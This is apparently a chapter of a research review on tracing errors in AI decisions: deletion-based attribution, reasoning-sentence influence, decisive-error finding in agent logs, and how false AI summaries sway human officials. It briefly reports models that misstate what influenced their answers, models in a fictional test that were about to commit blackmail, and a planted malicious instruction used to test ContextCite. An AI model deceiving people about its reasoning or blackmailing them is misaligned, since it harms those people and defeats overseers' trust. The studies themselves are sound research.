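Asking the model what it relied on takes less work than rerunning the decision, but it is unreliable. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven leading models on questions that came with a user's suggested answer. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but rarely without it. Nine of the models reported being influenced in only 1% to 31% of the cases where the suggestion was influential. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also reported being influenced by 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Training smaller models on the results of such tests improved their reports considerably, though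 they still made mistakes. Zhou and colleagues recommend using such reports as a supplement to rerunning.

They reran each question four times without the suggestion and counted the suggestion as influential if the suggested answer came up at most once. Four reruns are reasonable for averages over many questions but too few for one disputed case. If a model would still refuse half the time after a statement was deleted, this test would label the statement influential 31% of the time and non-influential another 31%.

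Other methods estimate the effect of every statement from a limited number of deletions. An early one is ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, built in four steps:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences from the input.
2. Measure how probable the model's original reply is without them.
3. Repeat with other random selections, for example 32 times.
4. Fit an equation that predicts this probability from which sentences were present, and use each sentence's weight as its score.

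The equation uses a rescaled probability, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), and the fitting method pushes most weights to zero. A reply usually depends on only a handful of sentences, so this method needs few deletions even for a long text. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for an input of 98 sentences.

To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the top-ranked sentences and measured how much the probability of the reply fell. They used two small models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of summarisation and question-answering tasks. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives they compared it with. When they planted a malicious instruction in the input, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

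A ContextCite score measures the probability of particular wording, but a model can express the same refusal in different words. The method can also score only the sentence that announces the decision, but it then holds the earlier part of the reply fixed. If the model has already written "the applicant has no arrears" in its reasoning, deleting that claim from the input may barely affect the final sentence. A reviewer can reduce this problem by having the model give its decision first.

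Later work has made such estimates cheaper. As *Tokengeist* (2026) explains, a successor called AT2 learns from past deletions how to read a model's attention, the internal weights that govern how it draws on earlier text, and so avoids most new deletions. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved a guarantee for estimating the effect of deleting each piece of text alone. If ε is the permitted error, the number of model evaluations grows in proportion to

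√(log(1/ε)) ÷ ε,

however long the input is. Halving the permitted error therefore slightly more than doubles the work. The guarantee assumes that the model is "stable", meaning roughly that complicated interactions between pieces of text have little effect. Liaw and colleagues found results consistent with this in a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which an agency that rents a closed model won't have.

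A low score from a deletion-based method can mean that a statement is irrelevant or that the model had already learned it in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared the rankings from four such methods, including ContextCite, before and after training models on relevant material. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. This ambiguity is a bigger problem for statements of law than for private facts, such as an applicant's arrears, which are unlikely to be in the training data.

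### Tracing influence through the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an error can enter there even when the input is correct. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the influence of each sentence in that reasoning. They cut the text just before a sentence, had the model continue from there 100 times, and kept the runs in which the next sentence had a different meaning. They then compared the final answers with those from 100 runs that kept the original sentence:

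importance(S) = D_KL[p(answer without S) ‖ p(answer with S)]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. It doesn't show the direction of a change, so the difference in percentage points is more useful for yes-or-no decisions. Macar and colleagues used that difference in their work on job applications.

Bogdan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model on ten hard maths problems, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those in which it calculated. In one solution, the model was heading for the wrong answer until it proposed a different method in the thirteenth sentence. Far more of the reruns succeeded after that point. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence of a typical one would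 take about 14,400 reruns. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't fully handle answers with several sufficient causes, where changing one sentence may have no effect.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs less computation, AttriCoT, in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It removes each sentence once, measures how much less probable the later sentences become, and fits a linear equation to the results. They tested it on four models and five sets of problems by removing the top-ranked sentences and measuring the fall in probability. On school maths problems, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the better version of a masking method from *Thought Anchors*, and at least 41% higher than asking a model to rank the sentences. But AttriCoT does not have the model write a new continuation, so it can't show whether the decision would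 have changed.

Editing the reasoning by hand can also understate a sentence's influence, because the new text may differ from what the model would have written. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns into the reasoning of models that were about to commit blackmail in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences had little effect, but sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Deleted ideas, especially plans, also tended to reappear later. Correcting the input and letting the model write all its reasoning again is therefore safer. An edited case file is less likely to cause the same problem, since the model didn't write the original, but the correction should still match the original's style and layout.

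The methods that need less computation are best for drawing up a shortlist. If 32 random deletions pick out three suspicious statements among 40, a reviewer can test those three with 400 full runs, including 100 of the original, instead of the 4,100 needed to test all 40. The shortlist may miss statements that matter only in combination. It will also miss every omission, because these methods work by deleting text and can't score a fact that the text left out.

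## Finding the decisive error in a long AI task

Many AI systems now work as agents, which plan, search, open files, calculate and write over dozens of steps, sometimes with several models passing work to each other. An agent may make several mistakes and correct some of them itself. Others stay hidden because, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, an agent can fail without the error message that ordinary software often gives.

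*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that had to find the region with the highest infant formula sales in early 2024. At step 2 it fetched a file with the wrong date. Evidence of the mistake did not appear until step 11, and the system gave the wrong region. A small model that read the log afterwards attributed the failure to a code error at step 6.

Unlike correcting a false line in a summary, correcting a step in the log of a long AI task may change everything the agent does afterwards. The reviewer therefore has to rerun the rest of the task to test each correction.

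### The definition

The *decisive error* is the earliest error whose correction turns failure into success. The idea comes from Who&When, a 2025 dataset of failed agent runs, and Zhang and colleagues set it out formally. Let τ be the log of a failed run. Let R(τ, t, a′) be the new run that results from replacing the action at step t with a correct action a′ and letting the system carry on from there. Let Ω be 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. The decisive error is then at step

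t* = min { t : Ω(R(τ, t, a′)) = 1 }

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, specify that the step must itself be wrong. Without that condition, the definition could pick an early, perfectly sound step where an unusually clever move would also have saved the run.

This is the but-for test applied to every step in turn, with "success" in place of "a different outcome".

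### An invented log

Suppose an agent advises on flood-relief grants for small firms. A firm that really does qualify applies, and the agent recommends refusal.

| Step | What the agent does | Check against the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notes the rules: fewer than 50 staff and at least £10,000 of uninsured losses | Correct |
| 2 | Records that the firm has 62 staff | False: it has 26 |
| 3 | Records that the firm opened in 1998 | False: 2008 |
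| 4 | Reads a scanned letter and records an insurance payment of £18,000 | False: £8,000 |
| 5 | Opens the payroll and changes the staff number to 26 | Correct |
| 6 | Subtracts the payment from £25,000 of damage, leaving £7,000 | Sound arithmetic, wrong input |
| 7 | Recommends refusal | Wrong: uninsured losses are £17,000 |

Correcting the staff number at step 2 doesn't change the outcome, because the agent fixes it at step 5. The opening date doesn't matter either, since no rule uses it. Correcting the insurance payment at step 4 raises the uninsured losses to £17,000 and produces an award, so the wrong payment figure is the decisive error. Writing in £17,000 at step 6 would also produce an award, but the agent's subtraction there was right for the figures it had.

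### Asking a model to read the log

Who&When contains 184 failed runs on general research and web tasks. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 came from teams of agents assembled by a program called CaptainAgent, and 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. Several annotators independently read the logs to find the responsible agent and the decisive step. They initially disagreed about 20% of the time and settled their differences by discussion.

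The dataset's creators tried three ways of having a language model find the error:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads forward and judges each step in order until it finds the decisive mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then halves that part again until one step is left.

None of them worked well at the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the original step accuracies were 25.5% on one part of the dataset and 8.8% on the other. Naming the right agent was easier than naming the right step. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the whole log but not the correct answer, it named the right agent in 59.5% of the automatically generated runs and the right step in 21.9%. On the Magentic-One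 runs, the figures were 37.9% and 3.4%.

In 2026, Deng and colleagues retested the three methods with three newer models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max) and compared the results with those of their own method, DeFA. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.0–62.5% | 14.7–17.9% | 60.9–72.8% |
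| Step by step | 41.3–46.7% | 22.3–27.2% | 59.2–60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9–64.1% | 31.5–37.5% | 60.9–64.7% |
| DeFA | 68.5–72.3% | 48.9–52.7% | 69.0–71.7% |

A model that reads everything at once usually gets close to the error but seldom identifies the exact step. DeFA does better by first mapping which steps used earlier results, then tracing suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12, left out a film when comparing two lists at step 16, and gave a wrong total at step 19. DeFA picked step 16, where the agent had the correct information but misused it.

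Some of the remaining misses may be due to unreliable labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and found the label uncertain in 14. In seven of those they saw no clear error at the labelled step, and in nine the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistakes. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. These are small samples, but *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that limitations in the benchmarks largely explain models' earlier poor scores.

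Creating the errors deliberately can make the labels more reliable. To build *Who&When Pro*, a successor dataset with 12,326 failed runs, researchers replayed the start of a successful run exactly and then injected a mistake. They kept only the injections that turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026). On 300 of the text runs, Deng and colleagues identified the right step up to 80.3% of the time, and even the all-at-once method reached about 70%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the dataset's single-agent runs because models already get nearly all of them right.

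Those scores probably overstate how well the models would do on real failures. An injected error occurs in a run that was otherwise going well, whereas an agent that fails on its own may have been confused for some time. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found cues in the *Who&When Pro* labels that could help a model guess the answer. On another benchmark, which mixes injected and natural failures, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, but only because it did better on the injected errors; it did worse on the natural ones. DeFA's score of about 50% on Who&When is more relevant to an official reviewing a real failure.

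### Correcting a step and running the rest

Zhang and colleagues used reruns to label errors automatically. A model given the right answer went through each failed run from the beginning, proposed a small correction at each step, and let the agents continue. The first step whose correction led to success was labelled as the decisive error. They also introduced errors into steps of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. This gave them more than 2,000 labelled runs, on which they trained a small model, AgenTracer-8B, to find the error just by reading the run. Without access to the correct answer, it identified the right step in 37.3% of the automatically generated Who&When runs and 20.7% of the Magentic-One runs. Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, scored 38.8% and 19.0%, so the small model was about as accurate after training, though both were wrong most of the time.

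Ma and colleagues used reruns to test a suspicion about a particular failure. Their system, DoVer, works in four stages:

1. Split the log wherever the agents made a new plan.
2. Have a model name a suspect step in each part.
3. Rewrite the plan or instruction at that step.
4. Restore the run to that point and let it continue, three times.

A suspicion counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction in at least two runs and still make little progress. On tasks from Who&When, DoVer validated 27 of 171 suspicions, partly validated 8 and refuted 31. The other 105 were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the correction. In one case, the new instruction told a web-browsing agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one page. A rerun that fails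 this way doesn't rule out the suspected step as the cause of the original failure.

An agency would have to save the system's full state at each step to restart a run partway through, as DoVer does. The published Who&When logs contain the agents' messages, but those weren't enough for a restart, so Ma and colleagues had to run the tasks again and save that state. An agency that stores only a transcript will be limited to the less accurate methods that read the log.

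### Corrections that succeed by luck

A rerun can succeed because the agent happened to take another path. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) restarted 536 failed web tasks up to three times each, and 6.9% succeeded without any correction. Successes were also inconsistent, as 39 of 54 runs that had originally succeeded failed at least once in three repeats. In one restart, the agent gave the accepted answer to a question about how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, while acknowledging that it had relied on general historical patterns instead of the records the task required.

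Luck is a particular problem for a definition that takes the *earliest* successful correction. Suppose the grant agent misreads the scanned letter 70% of the time. Anyone who restarts the run at step 1, 2 or 3 gives the agent a fresh chance to read the letter, and it will recommend an award 30% of the time whatever the correction was. A search that tries each step once, from the beginning, has a

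1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

chance of stopping before it reaches step 4, and would then blame a step that had no effect. DoVer's rule of two successes in three is safer, but it would still validate a correction at step 2 about 22% of the time.

The remedy is a control. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restore the run to the moment before a chosen step, substitute one action, and let the same agent finish five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action and subtract:

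repair = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action.

In the grant example, correcting the staff number scores 30 − 30 = 0 points. Correcting the insurance payment scores up to 100, because replaying the original step 4 keeps the false figure in place.

They applied this to 62 failures from a simulated back office for an online shop, chosen because the agents repeated them fairly reliably. Restarting at a random step with the original action still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Thirteen models each read the logs and proposed one correction per failure. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), but the differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably.

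In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and at least four of five reruns succeeded with each rewrite. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and all five reruns failed, although three of five succeeded with the original refund. Nobody could have learned from reading that model's explanation that its change made things worse.

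Simple reruns with a control are the best available evidence in a disputed case, provided the system's state was saved. Reading the log still helps in choosing which steps to test. When Luan and colleagues intervened once at a step that showed signs of trouble, they repaired 20.1% of the failures they studied, compared with 3.7% when they intervened at a random step. The interventions at suspicious steps also included tailored repair instructions, so the choice of step may not explain the whole gain.

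### Failures without one decisive error

The definition needs a test of success, and many decisions don't have one. Who&When's tasks have known answers, but there may be no single right answer to whether a charity deserves a discretionary grant. A reviewer can instead look for the earliest error whose correction changes the recommendation. This identifies an error that affected the decision, but it doesn't establish whether the new recommendation is better. Asking another model to judge success is risky. When Naagarajan and Streif tried this with a mid-sized model on customer-service tasks, the model labeled 99% of the runs as failures.

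Sometimes the test of success is wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents a system that runs code and examines error logs to separate agents' failures from defects in the task. Its best version came close to human agreement on software tasks, but weaker models too often attributed agents' failures to the task.

The decisive error is also hard to locate when an agent gives up. Naagarajan and Streif looked for the first action that made success impossible, such as an irreversible change to a booking, and could confirm one in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have reached the goal. Their standard is stricter than the Who&When definition, under which stopping can be the decisive error if the agent would have succeeded by continuing. By convention, the label for these failures is placed at the end, so a rule that always picks the last step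 was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, that rule did little better than chance.

A run may also have several possible repairs. An agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40 might succeed if someone corrects either step. Canale and Soulis accept both answers, whereas scoring against a single label would count one as wrong. The skipped document is usually the more useful finding for preventing the next failure, but the wrong refund may be easier to correct now. The method in *SIRCA* (2026) can identify several steps as root causes, and an optional stage picks one when a benchmark requires a single answer.

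The opposite problem arises when several errors are each enough to cause failure. If the payroll in the grant example had also wrongly listed 62 staff, the firm would have failed both rules. Correcting only the insurance payment or only the staff number would still end in refusal, so neither error would count as decisive, even though the refusal rested entirely on false figures. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) deals with interacting steps by changing them in combination and dividing the effect between them.

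## Estimating how a false AI statement changes what people decide

A reviewer can rerun an AI model without a false statement but can't make a person forget having read it. Most AI-assisted decisions end with a person, so the reviewer needs another way to estimate what that person would have decided from a correct file. Experiments on people give averages over many decisions, and drawing any conclusion about a single decision requires a further calculation.

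### Why the same officer can't simply decide again

Psychologists call it the *continued influence effect* when false information still affects people's reasoning after someone has corrected it. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect* describes the usual experiment, using Johnson and Seifert's story about a warehouse fire. Participants read 10 to 15 short statements. An early one implies that carelessly stored flammable materials caused the fire, and a later one corrects it. They then answer open questions about what happened. The false statement continues to affect their answers even when they remember the correction or researchers have warned them about the effect.

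The size of the effect varies a lot between stories. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* compares a warehouse fire with a van crash. After a plain correction, 65% of those who read the fire story acknowledged the correction but still referred to the false information at least once. The figure was 81% when the correction blamed the false statement on an error and 50% when it blamed it on a lie. In the van-crash story, the three figures were 22%, 25% and 18%. A reviewer can't know in advance which story a case file will resemble.

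These percentages may overstate the effect, because people asked about a fire might mention flammable materials without prompting. A control group accounts for this. As *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change in response to the correction of misinformation* explains, its members read the same material without the false statement and so need no correction. People who read the false statement and then the correction typically remain less accurate than the control group. In the invented benefit claim, an officer who read "250 metres" and later learned that the true figure was 50 is like someone in the corrected group. Applying the but-for test means estimating what that officer would have done in the control group.

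People may also stand by a choice they have already made. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI system's answers and could revise their own. In 171 cases the physician's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and the physician kept the wrong answer in 61 of them (36%). This is only indirect evidence, because some physicians may have distrusted the software rather than clung to their first answer. An official who has signed a refusal and faces a complaint about it has much more reason to defend it than a study volunteer has to defend an answer.

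### Using fresh reviewers

The practical substitute is to give the file to people who have never seen it:

1. Make two copies of the file, one as the officer received it and one with the error corrected.
2. Remove the original decision from both, along with any notes or letters that repeat the false statement.
3. Give each reviewer one copy at random, without saying which it is or that there may be an error.
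4. Allow the same time, and access to the same other documents, as the officer had.
5. Compare how often the two groups refuse the claim.

Each reviewer sees only one version, because someone who read both would remember the false statement when judging the corrected version. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the stricter reviewers all get the same version. Mixing the test files into ordinary work also helps, since reviewers who know they are in an experiment may check more carefully than usual.

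The drawback is that this method needs many decisions. Suppose the true refusal rates are 60% with the error and 45% without it. A study needs about 170 decisions on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 50 on each, the 95% interval around a 15-point difference would run from about −4 to 34 points, which is compatible with no effect.

Most agencies cannot ask 340 officers to read one file, but they can pool similar files and have each reviewer decide several. For example, they could pool 200 claims in which an AI summary overstated how far the claimant could walk. The analysis has to allow for some reviewers being stricter than others. Pooling gives a better estimate of how that kind of error affects decisions, but a less direct estimate of how it affected any particular claimant. For a single disputed file, a panel of ten reviewers per version can detect only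 very large effects.

### Trials of wrong AI advice

Several researchers have run experiments of this kind on doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied automation bias, which means relying too much on automated advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references. Half, chosen at random, received the original recommendations. The others received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

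Physicians with the sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% interval 8 to 20). The leading diagnosis was right for 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18 points (10 to 27).

This is close to the comparison the but-for test requires, because both groups had AI advice and only its accuracy differed. The averages probably understate the effect of one wrong recommendation, since they include three cases where both groups saw the same sound advice. If the planted errors had no effect on those three, correct leading diagnoses fell by about 37 points on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the fall among those who read the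 bad advice may have been larger. But the planted errors were clinically significant, so minor errors would probably have less effect.

Explaining AI advice doesn't reliably protect people from its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarises a randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not remove the effect.

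Wrong advice doesn't always make decisions worse, however. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes 76 questions that an AI model got wrong. People working alone answered 19.3% of them correctly, compared with 24.6% for people who saw the model's two most likely answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the questions were so hard that most people would have answered wrong without the AI, so it could mislead few of them. People who saw two suggestions could also choose between them, whereas a case summary usually states one figure as fact. The result is weak evidence that an officer would disregard a false statement in an easier case.

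### When people catch the error

Overall accuracy can improve even if people are bad at spotting the AI's mistakes. In the dermatology study, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw answers from the AI system CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, over 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure. Such studies can easily miss the harm from the remaining errors.

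In 48 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. The physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these, or 65%. How they judged CORA's citations made a large difference:

| Physician's view of the citations | Kept the right answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None supported CORA's wrong answer | 23 of 25 | 92% |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 | 35% |

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign citations at random. Physicians may have started to doubt their answer before seeing the citation, which made them more willing to see support in the passage. Still, the gap is large and the explanation is plausible. The passages came from real guidelines and textbooks, and were often about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer.

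The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of thinking about a question twice. It also can't show whether removing the citations would have made the physicians more careful.

The closest evidence on decisions by public bodies comes from debt cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles in which a company had bought a consumer's debt and asked for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant doesn't respond. Court staff have to check more than a dozen legal requirements and spend about four minutes on each case. The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether to count each requirement as satisfied and links to the exact quotation or table in the filings.

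In a randomized experiment, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without an AI assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. They also caught most of the assistant's mistakes. For several requirements, though, they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that students without the assistant had judged correctly. The researchers call these differences small but found them across requirements.

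The law students caught errors better than the physicians who were shown a wrong answer that seemed well supported, perhaps because the students had an easier check to make. Anyone can compare the date of a last payment with the highlighted line in a complaint, but it takes expertise to decide whether a textbook passage settles a diagnosis, and a relevant passage can be mistaken for a conclusive one. If that explanation is right, an officer would often catch the false walking distance in the benefit summary if the summary linked to the page of medical records with the true figure. The Home Office's asylum summaries had no such links to the interview transcript.

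Conditions in the study were also better than in most offices. The students had 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Staff with four minutes per case may check fewer of the links.

Worledge and colleagues planted no false statements, and their design could be adapted to study AI errors in live cases, where planting one would be unethical. An agency could have its AI tool summarize every case but show the summaries to only a random half of its officers. It would later identify the summaries containing false statements in both halves and compare the decisions made in those cases. This measures the effect of seeing a summary with a false statement versus seeing no summary, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the false statement from that of the true ones around it.

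### When outcomes are visible for only some decisions

A higher refusal rate shows that an error changed decisions, but not that it made them worse. Determining that requires knowing how each case would have turned out, which the decision often prevents. A judge who demands cash bail never learns whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

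In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial of 1,891 first-arrest cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no payment up front. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A further set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge saw in a random half of the cases.

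An unnecessary bail decision is one that imposes cash bail on someone who would not have committed a new crime if released on a signature bond. Nobody can count these directly. But random assignment means that the proportion of such people is the same in both halves, apart from chance. Each of them either gets a signature bond, and their good record is visible, or has to post cash bail. If the judge gives signature bonds to fewer of them in one half, more of them must face cash bail there. As shares of all cases in each half,

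unnecessary bail with the PSA − unnecessary bail without it = safe releases without the PSA − safe releases with it.

Here, a safe release is a signature bond for someone who commits no new crime. Both terms on the right are observable, so the researchers can calculate the change in unnecessary bail without knowing how much there was to begin with. This assumes that defendants don't know whether the judge saw the PSA, since knowing might affect their behaviour.

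A benefits agency could use the same method. Audits can show whether the people it paid were entitled to the money, but the agency rarely learns whether the people it refused were. Suppose correct awards make up 50% of all decisions when officers don't see an AI summary and 44% when they do. The summaries would then have added wrongful refusals equal to 6% of all decisions, though the agency wouldn't know the total number of wrongful refusals or which claimants the summaries affected.

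In Dane County, the recommendations did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. The judge agreed with the PSA in 70% of cases without seeing it and in about 76% after seeing it, according to the table of decisions in an earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues. The researchers describe these results as interim because they are based on around 40% of the trial's cases.

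No group in the trial had the PSA decide alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range of possible values for how its decisions would compare with the judge's. The range was narrow enough to show that automatically following the PSA would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decision to the judge. They found the same for Llama 3, a language model that received the same information as the PSA.

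Other evidence from the courts supports this. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. *Triage Score* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to a randomised trial of the PSA in Utah. A judge who often overrides a tool will probably override some of its mistakes. But false statements in AI summaries may well have more influence than mistakes in risk scores, because a risk score adds an opinion to a file that the judge can read, whereas a summary often replaces reading the file.

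### From an average to one refusal

Suppose fresh reviewers decide a large set of similar benefit files, and refuse 60% of those with a certain error and 45% of those without it. Suppose also that an officer refused a claimant whose file contained the error. The 15-point difference isn't the chance that the error caused that refusal, because it is an average over all the files, including the 40% of files with the error that reviewers still approved.

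The claimant needs the probability of necessity (PN), which came up earlier with the hardship grant. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give a formal definition, which here becomes

PN = P(no refusal without the error | the error was present and the claim was refused).

As with the model's runs, the two refusal rates only limit what this can be. If *r*₁ is the rate with the error and *r*₀ the rate without it, then

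max(0, *r*₁ − *r*₀) ÷ *r*₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(*r*₁, 1 − *r*₀) ÷ *r*₁.

With the rates above, the chance that the error was necessary for the refusal is at least (0.60 − 0.45) ÷ 0.60 = 25% and at most 0.55 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 92%.

The range is wide because very different patterns can produce the same two rates. The table sorts 100 files by what would happen to each with and without the error.

| What would happen to the file | Files, at the lower limit | Files, at the upper limit |
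|---|---|---|
| Refused either way | 45 | 5 |
| Refused only with the error | 15 | 55 |
| Refused only without the error | 0 | 40 |
| Approved either way | 40 | 0 |

Both columns have 60 refusals with the error and 45 without it. The error was necessary for 15 of those 60 refusals in the first column and 55 in the second.

The two limits are sometimes equal. In the earlier example, all 50 officers refused the claim with the invented guidance and 10 awarded it without the guidance, so both limits are 20%. If nobody refuses the corrected version, both limits are 100%.

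An extra assumption fixes the value at 25%. It is that the error never prevents a refusal, so no file belongs in the "refused only without the error" row. Tian and Pearl call this monotonicity, or "no prevention". Under it, the probability of necessity equals the lower limit:

PN = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) ÷ *r*₁ = 0.25.

This assumption is reasonable for the false walking distance, because an officer is unlikely to refuse a claimant who can walk 50 metres but approve the same person on being told 250. An invented source, however, could prevent a refusal, because some officers may recognise it as fake, distrust the whole summary and go back to the medical records, where they find evidence that supports the claim.

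We can also see how much the answer depends on the assumption. If *c* of every 100 files belong in the "refused only without the error" row, then

PN = (15 + *c*) ÷ 60.

The probability is 33% when *c* is 5 and reaches 50% only when *c* is 15. The upper limit of 92% requires decisions in 40 of every 100 files to shift in the opposite direction to the one expected, which would be very strange for most errors. For a false statement that plainly counts against the claimant, the true value is probably much closer to 25% than to 92%.

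### Proving that an error changed one's own case

With these results, whichever side has the burden of proof may lose. A claimant who must show that the error more likely than not changed the outcome can't do so, because the probability that it did may be as low as 25%. An English public body that must show the outcome was "highly likely" to be substantially the same without the error will also struggle, because the probability of that is at most 75% and could be as low as 8%. Under Australia's "realistic possibility" test, the claimant should succeed, because the probability that the error changed the outcome is at least 25%.

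A claimant can be sure of passing the more-likely-than-not test only if the error at least doubles the refusal rate, since the lower limit can also be written as 1 − *r*₀ ÷ *r*₁. In the benefit example, the refusal rate without the error would have to be 30% or lower. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubling of risk as their criterion for legal responsibility. They call this a conservative reading of the standard, because the probability of necessity can exceed 50% even when the risk has not doubled. A court that requires doubling will therefore turn away some claimants whose refusals did depend on the error.

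Sampling error makes the claimant's position weaker still. With 200 files of each version, the 95% interval for the lower limit runs from about 9% to 38%. An agency that uses such figures against a claimant should report this interval as well as the limit.

Facts about the particular decision can narrow the range. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives tighter limits from other measurements in the same studies, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so from partial knowledge of how the causes are connected. Suppose that half of the reviewers received only the AI summary and half also read the medical records:

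| What reviewers read | Refusals with the error | Refusals without it | Limits on PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 75% | 45% | 40% to 73% |
| Summary and medical records | 45% | 45% | 0% to 100% |
| Both groups together | 60% | 45% | 25% to 92% |

If access logs show that the officer never opened the medical records, the first row applies and the chance is between 40% and 73%. If the officer did read them, the limits alone don't narrow the chance at all, but it is zero under the no-prevention assumption. The claimant has good reason to ask for the access logs before paying for an experiment.

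Data on ordinary decisions can help too, as an invented lawsuit in Tian and Pearl shows. A patient chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. From those figures alone, the lower limit is 2 ÷ 16, or 12.5%. But the case also includes records of 2,000 patients who made their own choice. Of these, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who didn't.

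The trial implies that about 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among those who avoided it account for that number, so both drug-takers who died would have lived without it. The probability of necessity is 100%, ignoring sampling error. Tian and Pearl say they made up the numbers, but the reasoning applies whenever a trial randomly assigns something that people choose for themselves in ordinary life.

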